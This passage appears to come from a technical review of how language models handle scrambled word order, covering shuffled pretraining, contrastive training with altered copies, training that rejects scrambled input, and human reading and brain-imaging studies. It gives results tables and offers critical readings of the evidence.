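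Comparing average accuracy before and after an alteration can also miss most of the changes in individual answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares a model's answers to the original and altered versions of each problem, using two measures. *Invariance* counts pairs of answers that are both right or both wrong, while *robust correctness* counts only pairs that are both right. When the researchers added irrelevant statements, GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy hardly changed, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so nearly three in ten switched.

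## Changing the training to see where insensitivity comes from

A test on a finished model can show that it tolerates scrambled text, but several causes could produce that result. The task may not need word order, the architecture may handle order poorly, or the training may never have required the model to use it. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the training. Some removed word order from the training text and measured how much worse the model performed, while others added examples that a model gets wrong if it ignores order and measured the improvement.

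### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words in each sentence so that none stayed in its original position. In milder versions, they kept groups of two, three or four neighboring words together and shuffled the groups. They then trained every model further on unshuffled examples of each task, a step called *fine-tuning*.

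They compared these models with three others. The first was pretrained on normal text but had no position embeddings, the part of a token's starting vector that encodes its position, so it could not use word order. The second was pretrained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes nearly all information about which words occur in the same sentence. The third was not pretrained. The table gives accuracy in percent.

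| Pretraining | Inference (MNLI) | Entailment (RTE) | Duplicate questions | Film reviews | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 86.1 | 73.6 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Groups of four words shuffled | 83.8 | 70.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| Single words shuffled | 82.6 | 68.5 | about 91 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| No position embeddings | 63.4 | 54.8 | 87.8 | 83.2 | 57.2 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9 | 53.7 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 58.6 |
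| None | 65.7 | 53.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 56.6 |

Shuffling single words in the pretraining text lowers scores by an average of 3.3 points across seven tasks. Normal pretraining improves scores over a network with no pretraining, and the shuffled model keeps 72% of that improvement on film reviews, about 97% on duplicate questions, and between those amounts on the other tasks. Sinha and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together. A model can still learn from scrambled sentences that "soup" tends to appear with "cook" and "delicious".

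The high PAWS score is surprising because the sentences in each pair share most of their words. But the fine-tuning examples were in normal order, so the network could have learned to use order at that stage. To check, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too and then tested on normal text. Accuracy hardly changed on duplicate questions but fell clearly on PAWS and RTE. The 89.7% on PAWS is therefore evidence that a network can learn most of what the task needs during fine-tuning, not that it can do the task without order. Sinha and colleagues also cite a paper by Yu and Ettinger that found a shortcut in PAWS, based on how far the swapped words move, which may inflate all the PAWS scores.

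Without fine-tuning, the shuffled model does much worse than the model with normal pretraining. One test hides a verb and compares the probabilities each model gives to its singular and plural forms. The sentences have another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The normal model preferred the correct form 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, where guessing gives 50%. So the shuffled model learned little about verb agreement, and the benchmark tasks mostly didn't show this.

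### Word order that survives the shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, examined the same models and found that the shuffled text was not as orderless as it looked. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words *before* the tokenizer split them into pieces. Suppose the tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able":

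| Procedure | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| No shuffling | The · cook · serves · un · believ · able · soup |
| Shuffle words, then split | soup · un · believ · able · The · serves · cook |
| Split, then shuffle pieces | believ · The · soup · able · un · serves · cook |

In the second row, the three pieces are still adjacent and in order. When training masks "believ", the best clues are the tokens immediately before and after it, which the network can find only through its position embeddings. It therefore learns what it means for two tokens to be adjacent, even though no two neighboring words in its input belong together. In the third row, the adjacent tokens no longer provide these clues.

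Shuffling also leaves a little of the original order in short sentences. In a uniformly random shuffle of *n* words, any two original neighbors have a 1 in *n* chance of ending up side by side in the same order, which is 20% for a five-word sentence and 4% for a 25-word sentence.

A subtler leak of order information survives even when the tokens themselves are shuffled. Some words, such as "thank" (in "thank you"), are more common in short sentences than in long ones. High position numbers occur only in long sentences, so a token's position helps predict which word it is. Ravishankar and colleagues isolated this effect with artificial text. The position embeddings showed no pattern when all words were drawn from one frequency distribution, but nearby positions acquired similar embeddings when short and long sentences had different distributions. This gives the network rough information about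 distance, but little about English word order.

They compared the two shuffling procedures only in very small models, which were trained for a day on 100,000 sentences and never meant for fine-tuning. The leak is well established, but the comparison doesn't show how many points it added to the full-sized model's scores.

Sinha and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning alone can teach a model word order. Ravishankar and colleagues took the model pretrained without position embeddings and added new ones just before fine-tuning. Of five tasks, scores improved only on MNLI, where adding random noise also helped. Position embeddings seem to need some use during pretraining before fine-tuning can build on them, and pretraining on text whose words are shuffled but kept intact apparently provides that.

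Their probing results are harder to interpret. A simple classifier, given the final hidden states of two words in a normal sentence, could tell which came first about 80% of the time with the ordinary model, 65% to 72% with the shuffled one, and 50% to 53% with the one without position embeddings. Ravishankar and colleagues take this as evidence that the shuffled model retains information about natural word order. But both models with position embeddings receive each word's position as part of the input. The classifier may only be detecting that position in the last layer, and a model can pass it along without having learned that English puts the subject before the verb.

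Their stronger evidence comes from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles. The scores are accuracies except for ReCoRD, which uses F1.

| Task | Normal order | Single words shuffled | No position embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (plausible causes and effects) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
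| WSC (pronoun puzzles) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

In one such puzzle, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", the reader must work out who "he" is. Either name fits with "theory" and "convince", so the answer depends on who did the explaining, which English marks by word order. On WSC, the shuffled model does no better than the one with no position embeddings. On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, its lead over chance is less than half the ordinary model's. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove examples that word associations could solve, which probably explains why shuffled pretraining hurts more on these tasks than on GLUE.

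### Two later tests of the shuffled models

*Word Order and World Knowledge* (Zhao, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models on analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Washington is to the USA". The dataset has 4,815 analogies in eleven languages. In English, the model pretrained on normal word order ranked the right answer first 19.3% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the model pretrained with single words shuffled and 24.0% for the one with groups of four words shuffled. A model with random embeddings scored 1.7%.

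The obvious conclusion is that order contributes nothing to this kind of knowledge, but the control with words drawn by frequency complicates it. That model can have learned hardly any facts about the world, since its training text was a random list. Averaged over the eleven languages, it nevertheless scored 14.4%, slightly more than the 13.9% of the model trained on normal text. The individual relations help explain this:

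| Relation | Normal order | Single words shuffled | Words drawn by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 29.6 | 31.9 | 16.2 |
| Capital | 23.1 | 29.7 | 22.3 |
| Followed by | 31.6 | 27.4 | 29.2 |

For "country", performance depends on which words occurred in the same sentences, not on their order, which supports Sinha and colleagues. For "followed by", the random list works almost as well as real text. This may be because many of the answers resemble the question in wording, as the names of consecutive seasons of a sports league would. If so, a good score on this relation is weak evidence of knowledge, whether or not the training text kept its word order.

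A second follow-up concerns grammar. Sinha and colleagues had trained a small parser on the hidden states and counted how many grammatical links between words it recovered. On one collection, it recovered 80% of the links from the normal model, 69% from the single-word shuffled model and 74% from the model trained on words drawn by frequency. That last model's training text contained almost no grammar, so the parser must have learned most of its skill from its own 12,543 training sentences rather than from the model.

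Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, used the simpler structural probe, which fits only a linear map. It recovered 81.5% of the links from BERT-base and at most 9.3% from the shuffled RoBERTa. One can work out what guessing would give. A tree over *n* words uses *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so a random tree contains any particular link with probability

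$$\frac{n-1}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{2}{n}$$

For a 21-word sentence this is 9.5%, so by this measure the shuffled model's hidden states contain no usable information about grammar. Links within set phrases such as "as well as" were among the hardest to recover from the shuffled model, though they were among the easiest to recover from BERT.

I would treat the 9.3% with some caution, because BERT-base differs from the shuffled model in more than the order of its training text. The natural control would be the RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues trained on the same text in normal order. A score at chance level is also surprisingly low, because many grammatical links join adjacent words and a probe could beat chance just by linking neighbors. Ravishankar and colleagues, using another probe, found that the shuffled model came closest to the ordinary one on those short links.

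### Altered copies as positive pairs

The models above learned from text with no word order. Other training methods keep the original sentence but teach the network that an altered copy of it should have nearly the same vector. Contrastive training can do this with the following loss, in the form that Gao and colleagues use:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\operatorname{sim}(h_i,h_i^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\operatorname{sim}(h_i,h_j^{+})/\tau}}$$

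Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the vector of sentence *i*, *h*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> is the vector of its positive partner, "sim" is the cosine, and *N* is the number of sentences processed together. The partners of the other sentences serve as negatives. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

With τ = 0.1 and a batch of two, if a sentence has a cosine of 0.6 with its partner and 0.5 with the other sentence's partner, the loss is −log(*e*<sup>6</sup>/(*e*<sup>6</sup> + *e*<sup>5</sup>)), or 0.31. Raising the first cosine to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.02. The formula doesn't depend on what the partner means, so if a random edit changes a sentence about a cook serving a guest into one about a guest serving a cook, training still pulls the two vectors together.

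Wei and Zou did not train contrastively, but *Text Transformations in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), a review, lists their random swaps and deletions among the ways to make positive pairs. *CLEAR* and *ConSERT* apply similar edits directly:

| Method | Deletion or masking | Reordering |
|---|---|---|
| *CLEAR* | Replaces 70% of tokens with a deletion marker, merging neighboring markers | Swaps five pairs of short spans |
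| *ConSERT* | Sets the embeddings of 15% of tokens to zero | Shuffles the position numbers, leaving the tokens alone |

*CLEAR* tested rates from 30% to 90% and found that 70% worked best, although it acknowledges that losing a word such as "not" can change the meaning. *Sentence Representation Learning with Generative Objective rather than Contrastive Objective* (2022) describes a non-contrastive method that also reorders tokens, in the stated hope of making its encoder "less sensitive to token orders".

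An equivalence test on an embedding model trained on sentence pairs partly measures how the model was trained. *ANALOGICAL* counts a reordered sentence as equivalent to its original, and *ConSERT* trains a network to give the two similar embeddings. A *ConSERT* model would therefore probably do well on that test and badly on the lists of Zhu and de Melo, where the reordered copy is a wrong answer. Neither result would show much about how language models in general represent sentences. Anyone running these tests on an embedding model first needs to know which pairs it was trained on.

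These edits affect the resulting vectors less predictably than one would expect from the training loss. *CLEAR* compares models trained using deletion with and without reordering. When sentences were represented by the classification token's vector, adding reordering lowered the average match with human similarity ratings from 58.1 to 49.6 with word deletion, but raised it from 37.5 to 61.5 with span deletion. After fine-tuning, scores for judging whether a sentence is grammatical followed the same pattern, falling from 62.1 to 59.1 with word deletion and rising from 59.8 to 64.3 with span deletion. Training also included ordinary masked-word prediction, which continues to encourage sensitivity to word order.

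### Dropout instead of edits

*SimCSE*, the method of Gao and colleagues, makes positive pairs without editing the sentence. Like *LLM2Vec*, it processes the same sentence twice with *dropout*, which here switches off a random 10% of the network's units each time. Removing these random differences lowered the match with human ratings from 82.5 to 71.1 without dropout, and to 43.6 with the same units off both times. Deleting even one word from the copy also lowered the match, as the earlier comparison showed.

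*ConSERT* seems to contradict this, but it tests a different kind of dropout. According to *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), *ConSERT* compared edits and found that shuffling and erasing tokens worked best and clearly beat dropout. However, *ConSERT* turns off BERT's usual dropout and applies dropout only to the token embeddings at the input, whereas *SimCSE* keeps it throughout the network. So *ConSERT* does not show that shuffling beats *SimCSE*'s kind of dropout.

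Human similarity ratings are also a weak test of whether training pairs have the right labels, because a model can learn something badly wrong about meaning and lose only a few points. Gao and colleagues trained BERT with various kinds of labeled sentence pairs as positives, which the model learns to place close together. Training on entailed pairs gave a score of 84.9. Training on contradictory pairs, which taught BERT to place a sentence near its contradiction, still gave 77.6, higher than training on pairs made by deleting a single word.

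Dropout pairs also have a weakness, because both copies are the same length and the network can partly use that to match them. *ESimCSE* (2021) addresses this by repeating some words in one copy, because random insertion and deletion can change a sentence's meaning greatly. For ordinary classifiers, *AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) inserts only punctuation marks, which keeps every word in its original order. Classifiers trained this way did better than ones trained with Wei and Zou's edits on all five datasets tested. Both methods suggest that an altered copy can be useful without removing or reordering any words.

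Chuang, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *DiffCSE*, go further and train the encoder to register an edit. They keep the dropout pairs of *SimCSE* and add a second task:

1. Mask some words of a sentence and let a small language model fill the gaps. "The cook is serving delicious soup" might become "The cook is serving hot soup".
2. Give a second network the edited sentence, together with the *original* sentence's vector.
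3. Train this network to mark each word as original or replaced, and let the error signal adjust the encoder too.

"Hot soup" is perfectly good English, so the edited sentence alone offers no sign that anything has changed. The second network can spot the replacement only if the original's vector carries some trace of "delicious". Chuang and colleagues call the aim *equivariance*. For an encoder *f* and an edit *T*, it means that

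$$f(T(x))=T'(f(x))$$

so the edit changes the vector in a regular way *T*′. Invariance is the special case in which *T*′ changes nothing. The encoder should be invariant to dropout but not to replaced words.

With BERT, the average match with human ratings on seven datasets rose from 76.3 for *SimCSE* to 78.5. The gain is modest, though a test on near-copies with a changed meaning might show it more clearly. Removing the contrastive part and keeping only the second task lowered the score on one dataset by 30%, so sensitivity alone doesn't produce a good embedding. The second task involves only replaced words, so it doesn't directly train the model to detect when two words have traded places.

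Newer embedding models often learn from pairs of different texts instead, such as questions and the passages that answer them. With pairs like these, the loss doesn't directly constrain the embedding of a scrambled sentence. That embedding then depends on the network's earlier training and on whether any negatives differ from the anchor mainly in word order.

Some networks, such as BART and T5 (both from 2019), learn from damaged text without having to treat it as equivalent to the original. An encoder reads the corrupted text and a decoder writes the repair. BART writes out the whole passage, restoring missing stretches and, in some versions, the order of the sentences, while T5 writes only the missing stretches. This *denoising* objective differs from contrastive training because the decoder needs information about where the damage is, which would be lost if the encoder gave damaged and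 intact text identical vectors. But denoising also trains the network to recover the original. If BART handles a sentence with a gap as well as the complete one, it may well have filled the gap, which is the repair explanation from the tests of model answers.

### Teaching a model to reject scrambled input

Training can also make models more sensitive to word order. *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) adds one scrambled example to the training set for every normal one and gives the scrambled examples a new label, "invalid". These are an even mix of texts with single words, word pairs or groups of three words shuffled. The table shows the percentage of inputs that BERT then classified as invalid.

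| Input | Intact | Groups of three shuffled | Pairs shuffled | Single words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, first sentence altered | 1.4 | 94.5 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| MNLI, second sentence altered | 1.4 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Grammar judgments (CoLA) | 2.3 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 97.9 |

The models trained on MNLI also flagged at least 93% of scrambled examples from ANLI, a set of inference questions they had not trained on. The architecture can therefore detect scrambling, but ordinary training on these tasks doesn't require it to.

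However, this training does not teach a model to notice a role swap, because a swapped sentence is still fluent English. HANS better shows how far the benefit extends, because all its sentences are well formed. For cases like "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced", accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1%. For misleading clauses, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran", it rose from 2.7% to 11.5%. Accuracy improved even though the training examples contained no such sentences, but both figures are still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They may also overstate the gain if "invalid" answers were counted as "not entailed".

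Accuracy fell, however, on some HANS examples where the second sentence shares its words with the first and does follow from it. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the model stopped using the shortcut that had given the right answer on these examples. The model now makes fewer obstinate errors and more fickle ones. Chen, Ji and Evans found a similar trade-off with synonyms and antonyms.

The labels are part of the problem. Shuffling "The cat sat on the mat" in groups of three words can only produce "On the mat the cat sat", which is good English and means the same, but Forced Invalidation would label it invalid. Ordinary BERT accepted 185 of 967 texts shuffled in groups of three as grammatical. Al-Negheimish and colleagues count all 185 as mistakes, though a few may have been fine. Like *CLEAR* and *ConSERT*, Forced Invalidation wrongly treats every random edit alike, but it gives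 them the opposite label.

It also worked poorly on SWAG, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene. Shuffling the opening sentence still barely affected the answers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that a model could answer 60% of the questions without seeing that sentence, so shuffling it could not lower the score much.

### Place names and their anagrams

*Symphonym* (Gadd, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a training recipe creates insensitivity. It describes a network that reads place names letter by letter in 36 writing systems and gives similar vectors to names that sound alike, so that "London" matches its Russian spelling. Because the network reads letters in sequence, it is capable of telling anagrams apart. Gadd tested whether it did, using 319 names and a threshold of 0.7, above which the search system accepts a match.

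| Compared with the original name | Accepted, first version | Accepted, second version |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine variant of the name | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| The same letters in random order | 70.5% | 5.0% |

In the first version, a genuine variant scored higher than a random anagram of the same name only 74.6% of the time. Gadd traces this to the training examples, none of which penalized the network for confusing a name with its anagram. Gadd had also added random typing errors to make the model robust, including swaps of adjacent letters that turn "London" into "Lodnon". These swaps were the only training signal about letter order, and they taught the network that swaps don't matter.

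For the second version, Gadd added rearranged names as negatives, using the same kind of triplet loss as Sentence-BERT. A typing error and an anagram are both rearrangements, so the two kinds of example could contradict each other. Gadd therefore uses a rearrangement as a negative only if at least half of the letters have moved. "Lodnon" moves two letters out of six, so it still counts as a harmless error. By this rule alone, a simple typing error in a four-letter name would count as a negative, since "Lyno" moves half the letters of "Lyon". The new version mostly separates the two kinds. It accepts 98.4% of names with one adjacent swap, accepts no fully reversed names, and ranks a genuine variant above an anagram 95% of the time.

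The second version also ranked the right match first more often on a benchmark of medieval names, in 89.3% of searches instead of 85.2%. It was slightly worse at separating true from false matches across a large collection, as measured by the area under the ROC curve, which fell from 0.932 to 0.927. We can't attribute either change to the anagrams, because Gadd also changed the training names, expanded the character set and corrected a fault that had given Chinese names Japanese pronunciations. The sharp drop in accepted anagrams is easier to attribute to the new negatives, since they target exactly that error.

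The same repair is harder to apply to sentences. A randomly rearranged place name is almost never another spelling of that name, but a rearranged sentence can keep its meaning, so someone has to check what the negatives mean. Gao and colleagues took checked negatives from inference datasets, where people had written a false statement to go with each original. Adding these contradictions as negatives to training on entailed pairs raised the match with human ratings from 84.9 to 86.2. This gain may understate what the checked negatives teach, because training with contradictions as positives had lowered the same score by only about seven points.

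## How much word order and single words matter in language and to readers

A model that gives the same answer after someone scrambles its input has made a mistake only if the order carried information that the words did not. "Ate soup guest" almost certainly means that a guest ate soup, so a competent reader should understand it in any order. "Thanked cook guest" doesn't show who thanked whom, so a reader who confidently chose one interpretation would be guessing. How sensitive a good model should be to word order therefore depends on how common each kind of sentence is.

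### Recovering a sentence from its words

Whitammer and colleagues wrote a program that takes a sentence's words in random order and searches for the order to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability. Most sentences have far too many possible orders to try them all, so the program improves one version step by step:

1. Cut the current version in three to five places and consider ways to rearrange the pieces between the cuts.
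2. Estimate which rearrangements would help, using the probability that each word follows each of the others in the current context.
3. Score 128 promising versions with GPT-2 and keep the best one if it beats the current version.

The program stops searching after 128 rounds without improvement. Three people compared its results with 250 original Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 49 words. It had restored 47 exactly. For sentences under 20 words, more than half of the results had the same meaning as the original or a similar one, but this share dropped sharply for longer sentences. Even a small error can change the meaning, as when the program turned "This much-needed paper fills a gap in the literature" into "This paper fills a much-needed gap in the literature".

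Earlier context makes word order easier to recover. When only the last seven tokens of a 50-token passage were out of order, GPT-2 gave the true order the highest probability of the 5,040 possible orders in 83% of cases. The passages came from a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, which may have made the task easier.

Whitammer and colleagues then trained BERT on normal text from the GLUE tasks and tested it on original, shuffled and recovered sentences. The scores are accuracies in percent, except the grammar score, which is a correlation times 100.

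| Task | Original order | Random order | Recovered order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MNLI) | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 87.3 | 72.3 | 84.4 |
| Film reviews | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Grammar judgments | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

On MNLI, shuffling the words lowered BERT's score by 18.2 points, and the search recovered 13.9 of them. The search had only the words, so it can't have given BERT any information about their original order. Most of the loss on shuffled text must therefore have come from its unfamiliar form rather than from missing information.

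Whitammer and colleagues conclude that the words alone account for at least 94% of BERT's accuracy on film reviews and 95% on the entailment tasks. These figures include the accuracy expected from guessing. Recovered text still keeps 86% of the original above-chance accuracy on film reviews and about 91% on MNLI.

The search is weaker evidence for their broader claim that reordering an English sentence rarely changes its message, because it looks for the most likely order and doesn't check whether other sensible orders exist. The word-swapped pairs in PAWS show that such orders often exist. The program also can't tell a sentence from one with the roles swapped, and it changed "The mouse chases the cat" into "The cat chases the mouse". The results do support the claim that, in short sentences, the most likely order usually means about the same as the original.

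### How often order decides who did what

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often people can tell who did an action without word order or case endings. They took clauses from ordinary English and Russian text and kept only the verb, the subject noun and the object noun, without case endings. Participants saw the verb, then the two nouns in random order, and chose which one did the action. English speakers were right about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that did a similar task using word vectors had a median accuracy of 87% across collections of text in 30 languages.

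Mahowald and colleagues infer that grammar is necessary in at most 10% to 15% of such clauses. But people who guess at random are still right half the time, so an error rate of 11% could come from up to 22% of clauses. The results for individual clauses suggest a figure in between. Across the four English experiments, people were right 80% of the time or less on 15% to 21% of clauses.

People did best when the subject was alive and the object was a thing, as in "guys cooked food", and worst in the reverse case, as in "shops have owners". Clauses with two people were also hard, since "Petrarch meets Laura" is as plausible as "Laura meets Petrarch".

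The experiments excluded pronouns, which occur in most English clauses of this type and often show their role by their form, as "they" and "them" do. Including pronouns raises the estimate to about 95%. But a full sentence contains many relations that three words leave out, such as which person is hungry or which verb "not" applies to.

These figures help explain why ordinary benchmarks are poor at detecting models that ignore word order. A model that always chose the more plausible doer would be right about nine times in ten on random clauses, but only half the time on reversible ones like "The lawyer saved the author".

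In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) looked for this difference inside BERT and GPT-2. For each layer, they trained a small classifier to tell from a noun's vector whether the noun was a subject or an object. They then separated nouns in their expected role from nouns in an unexpected one, such as the onion in "The onion chopped the chef".

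The classifier identified expected roles well from the first layer onward. It did poorly on unexpected roles in the early layers, where the vectors mostly reflected the kind of noun, and became accurate only in later layers. Because expected roles are so common, the average over all nouns was high at every layer and hid this change.

In a stricter test of the classifier, Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object of real sentences, which left the set of words unchanged. In the higher layers, the classifier usually identified a word's role correctly both before and after the swap. The vectors of individual words therefore record roles that depend on order alone. This fits Denning and colleagues' finding that some attention heads track roles even though the sentence vector barely reflects them.

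It is less certain that the network uses grammar for this rather than a simpler rule, such as "the earlier noun is the subject". To check, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. On unexpected roles, these classifiers did about as well as chance. However, in short clauses, this shuffling can also make the simpler rule fail. For example, it can turn "the chef chopped the onion" into "the chopped onion chef the", which puts the onion before the chef.

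### Why missing words make order more important

Readers can often work out the order of scrambled words because they have all the words, and they can often guess a missing word because the others are in order. Removing words and scrambling the rest should therefore hurt comprehension more than the two separate effects added together.

In a language whose only sentence is "cooks serve soup", a reader who sees any two of the words, in any order, knows which word is masked. If two words are masked, a reader who knows the word order can still fill both gaps correctly, but a reader who doesn't can only guess which word belongs in which gap.

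| Words masked | Correct with order | Correct without order | Value of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 3 | 100% | 33% | 1.58 bits |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D=\sum_y p_o(y)\,\log_2\frac{p_o(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub>(*y*) is the probability that a gap contains the word *y* given the ordered context, and *p*<sub>u</sub>(*y*) is the probability given only the set of visible words. When two words are masked, the correct word has *p*<sub>o</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>u</sub> = ½, so *D* is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

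*Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) compared the best possible predictions of masked words with and without word order. Nobody knows the true probability of every English sentence, so the paper used an artificial language whose grammar had rules with fixed probabilities, which made it possible to calculate these predictions. The two sets of predictions were close when one word was masked and differed more as more words were masked.

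Lasri and colleagues also trained two versions of BERT on this language, one with position embeddings and one without. The two performed similarly when one word was masked. When more words were masked, the version with position embeddings stayed close to the best predictions possible with word order, while the other matched the best possible without it and so could not reconstruct the missing information. They caution that their language has a fixed word order, so the result may not carry over to natural languages, where order varies more.

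The same reasoning should apply to deletion, which removes the same clues and also hides where the gap is. Researchers who measure the effects of deletion and reordering separately therefore can't add them to predict the effect of doing both. They would need to test four versions of each sentence: intact, with words deleted, with words reordered, and with both changes.

### Languages with more inflection than English

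In English, word order usually marks who did what to whom. Russian mostly uses word endings for this, so swapping two nouns along with their endings often leaves the roles unchanged. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that order is redundant in about 98% of Russian clauses when the endings are present. A reordering that reverses the roles in English can therefore be a paraphrase in Russian, so benchmark designers can't simply reuse labels from one language in the other.

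One might expect models to tolerate reordering better in Russian, too. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested this with mBERT and XLM-R, two masked language models that each learned from about 100 languages. They masked one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language and asked for the exact word. They then repeated the test after one of three changes:

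- In full reordering, all the words changed places at random.
- In partial reordering, only the content words did, while words like "the" and "of" stayed put.
- In head-level reordering, each word that governs others traded places with one of them, as when a verb changes places with its object.

The table gives XLM-R's accuracy in percent, with the share of words that the head-level swaps moved.

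| Language | Original | Full | Partial | Head-level | Words moved by head-level swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 7.9 | 46% |
| German | 33.8 | 1.3 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 34% |
| Spanish | 33.8 | 1.3 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 45% |
| Russian | 29.3 | 1.3 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 57% |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 48% |

Russian word endings did not obviously protect the models against reordering. Head-level reordering removed 73% of XLM-R's accuracy in Russian and 74% in English, but only 50% in German. Feldman and colleagues suggest that German inflection and function words slightly reduce the loss. However, the swaps also moved the fewest words in German and the most in Russian. Relative to the share of words moved, both models lost 15% to 21% less accuracy in Russian than in English. This comparison is crude, because the loss needn't be proportional to the number of words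 moved, but the table doesn't rule out some benefit from Russian endings.

The collapse under full reordering doesn't necessarily contradict Lasri and colleagues' finding that order mattered little with one masked word. Their model without position embeddings had learned from unordered text, whereas mBERT and XLM-R had learned from ordered text. In a scrambled sentence, the mask lands in a random place, where its neighbors may suggest the wrong kind of word. The collapse shows how heavily these models rely on order, but it doesn't measure how much information the order contains. Feldman and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, and a person who saw the scrambled words might not guess the exact missing word either.

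The form of a word matters more in some languages than in others. Feldman and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form, such as "book" for "books", and accepted the dictionary form of the masked word as the answer. XLM-R's accuracy fell by 28% in English, 47% in Spanish, 56% in German and 57% in Russian, and hardly changed in Chinese, which has almost no inflection. Deleting a Russian noun therefore removes both its meaning and an ending that helps identify the roles of the remaining words.

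Replacing words with their dictionary forms and reordering them together lowers accuracy by less than the sum of the two separate losses. Feldman and colleagues see this as possible evidence that order and inflection carry overlapping information, but they warn that accuracy can't fall below zero, which limits the combined loss. In English, partial reordering lowered XLM-R's accuracy by 13.7 points with normal words and 9.5 points with dictionary forms. The model kept about 55% of its accuracy in both cases, so the interaction disappears when we compare proportions instead of points.

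### What people's brains do with scrambled sentences

In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) scanned 47 people while they read twelve-word sentences, one word at a time. The scans measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity, in brain areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. To scramble a sentence, the researchers repeatedly swapped a random word with its neighbor. After seven swaps, "on their last day they were overwhelmed by farewell messages and gifts" became "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts".

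In the first experiment, the signal for intact sentences was 1.06% above the resting level. Seven word swaps did not lower it (the change was +0.06 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero), but lists of unconnected words lowered it by 0.73 points. In the second experiment, the researchers also moved related content words as far apart as possible, which lowered the signal by 0.35 points, nearly as much as the 0.46-point drop for word lists.

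Mollica and colleagues explain the difference by how closely nearby words are associated, which they measured with pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information is positive when words *a* and *b* occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. Local swaps keep related words close together, so the average for nearby words stays high. The researchers conclude that the brain areas studied combine nearby words into larger meanings even when the word order is ungrammatical.

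Readers could also have repaired the sentences as they read. Mollica and colleagues thought this unlikely, because in a separate task people became worse at restoring the original order with each added level of scrambling. In *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024) reply that a reader needs only to form some grammatical sentence, not the original one. They showed people one word at a time and let them rearrange the words each time a new word appeared. People turned locally scrambled sentences into fairly grammatical ones, but had much more trouble when related words were far apart or the whole sentence was reversed.

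Backward sentences can show whether the brain's response depends on associations between nearby words or on whether the reader can build a grammatical structure. Every word keeps its neighbors, but the grammar is hard to repair. In scans of 21 people, backward sentences produced about 67% of the normal response, while grammatical nonsense, made by replacing content words with unrelated ones, produced about 97%. Both results fit the grammatical explanation and count against the one based on word associations. The evidence that readers repair the grammar is less direct, because people could take their time when rearranging words but saw each word for only about a third of a second in the scanner.

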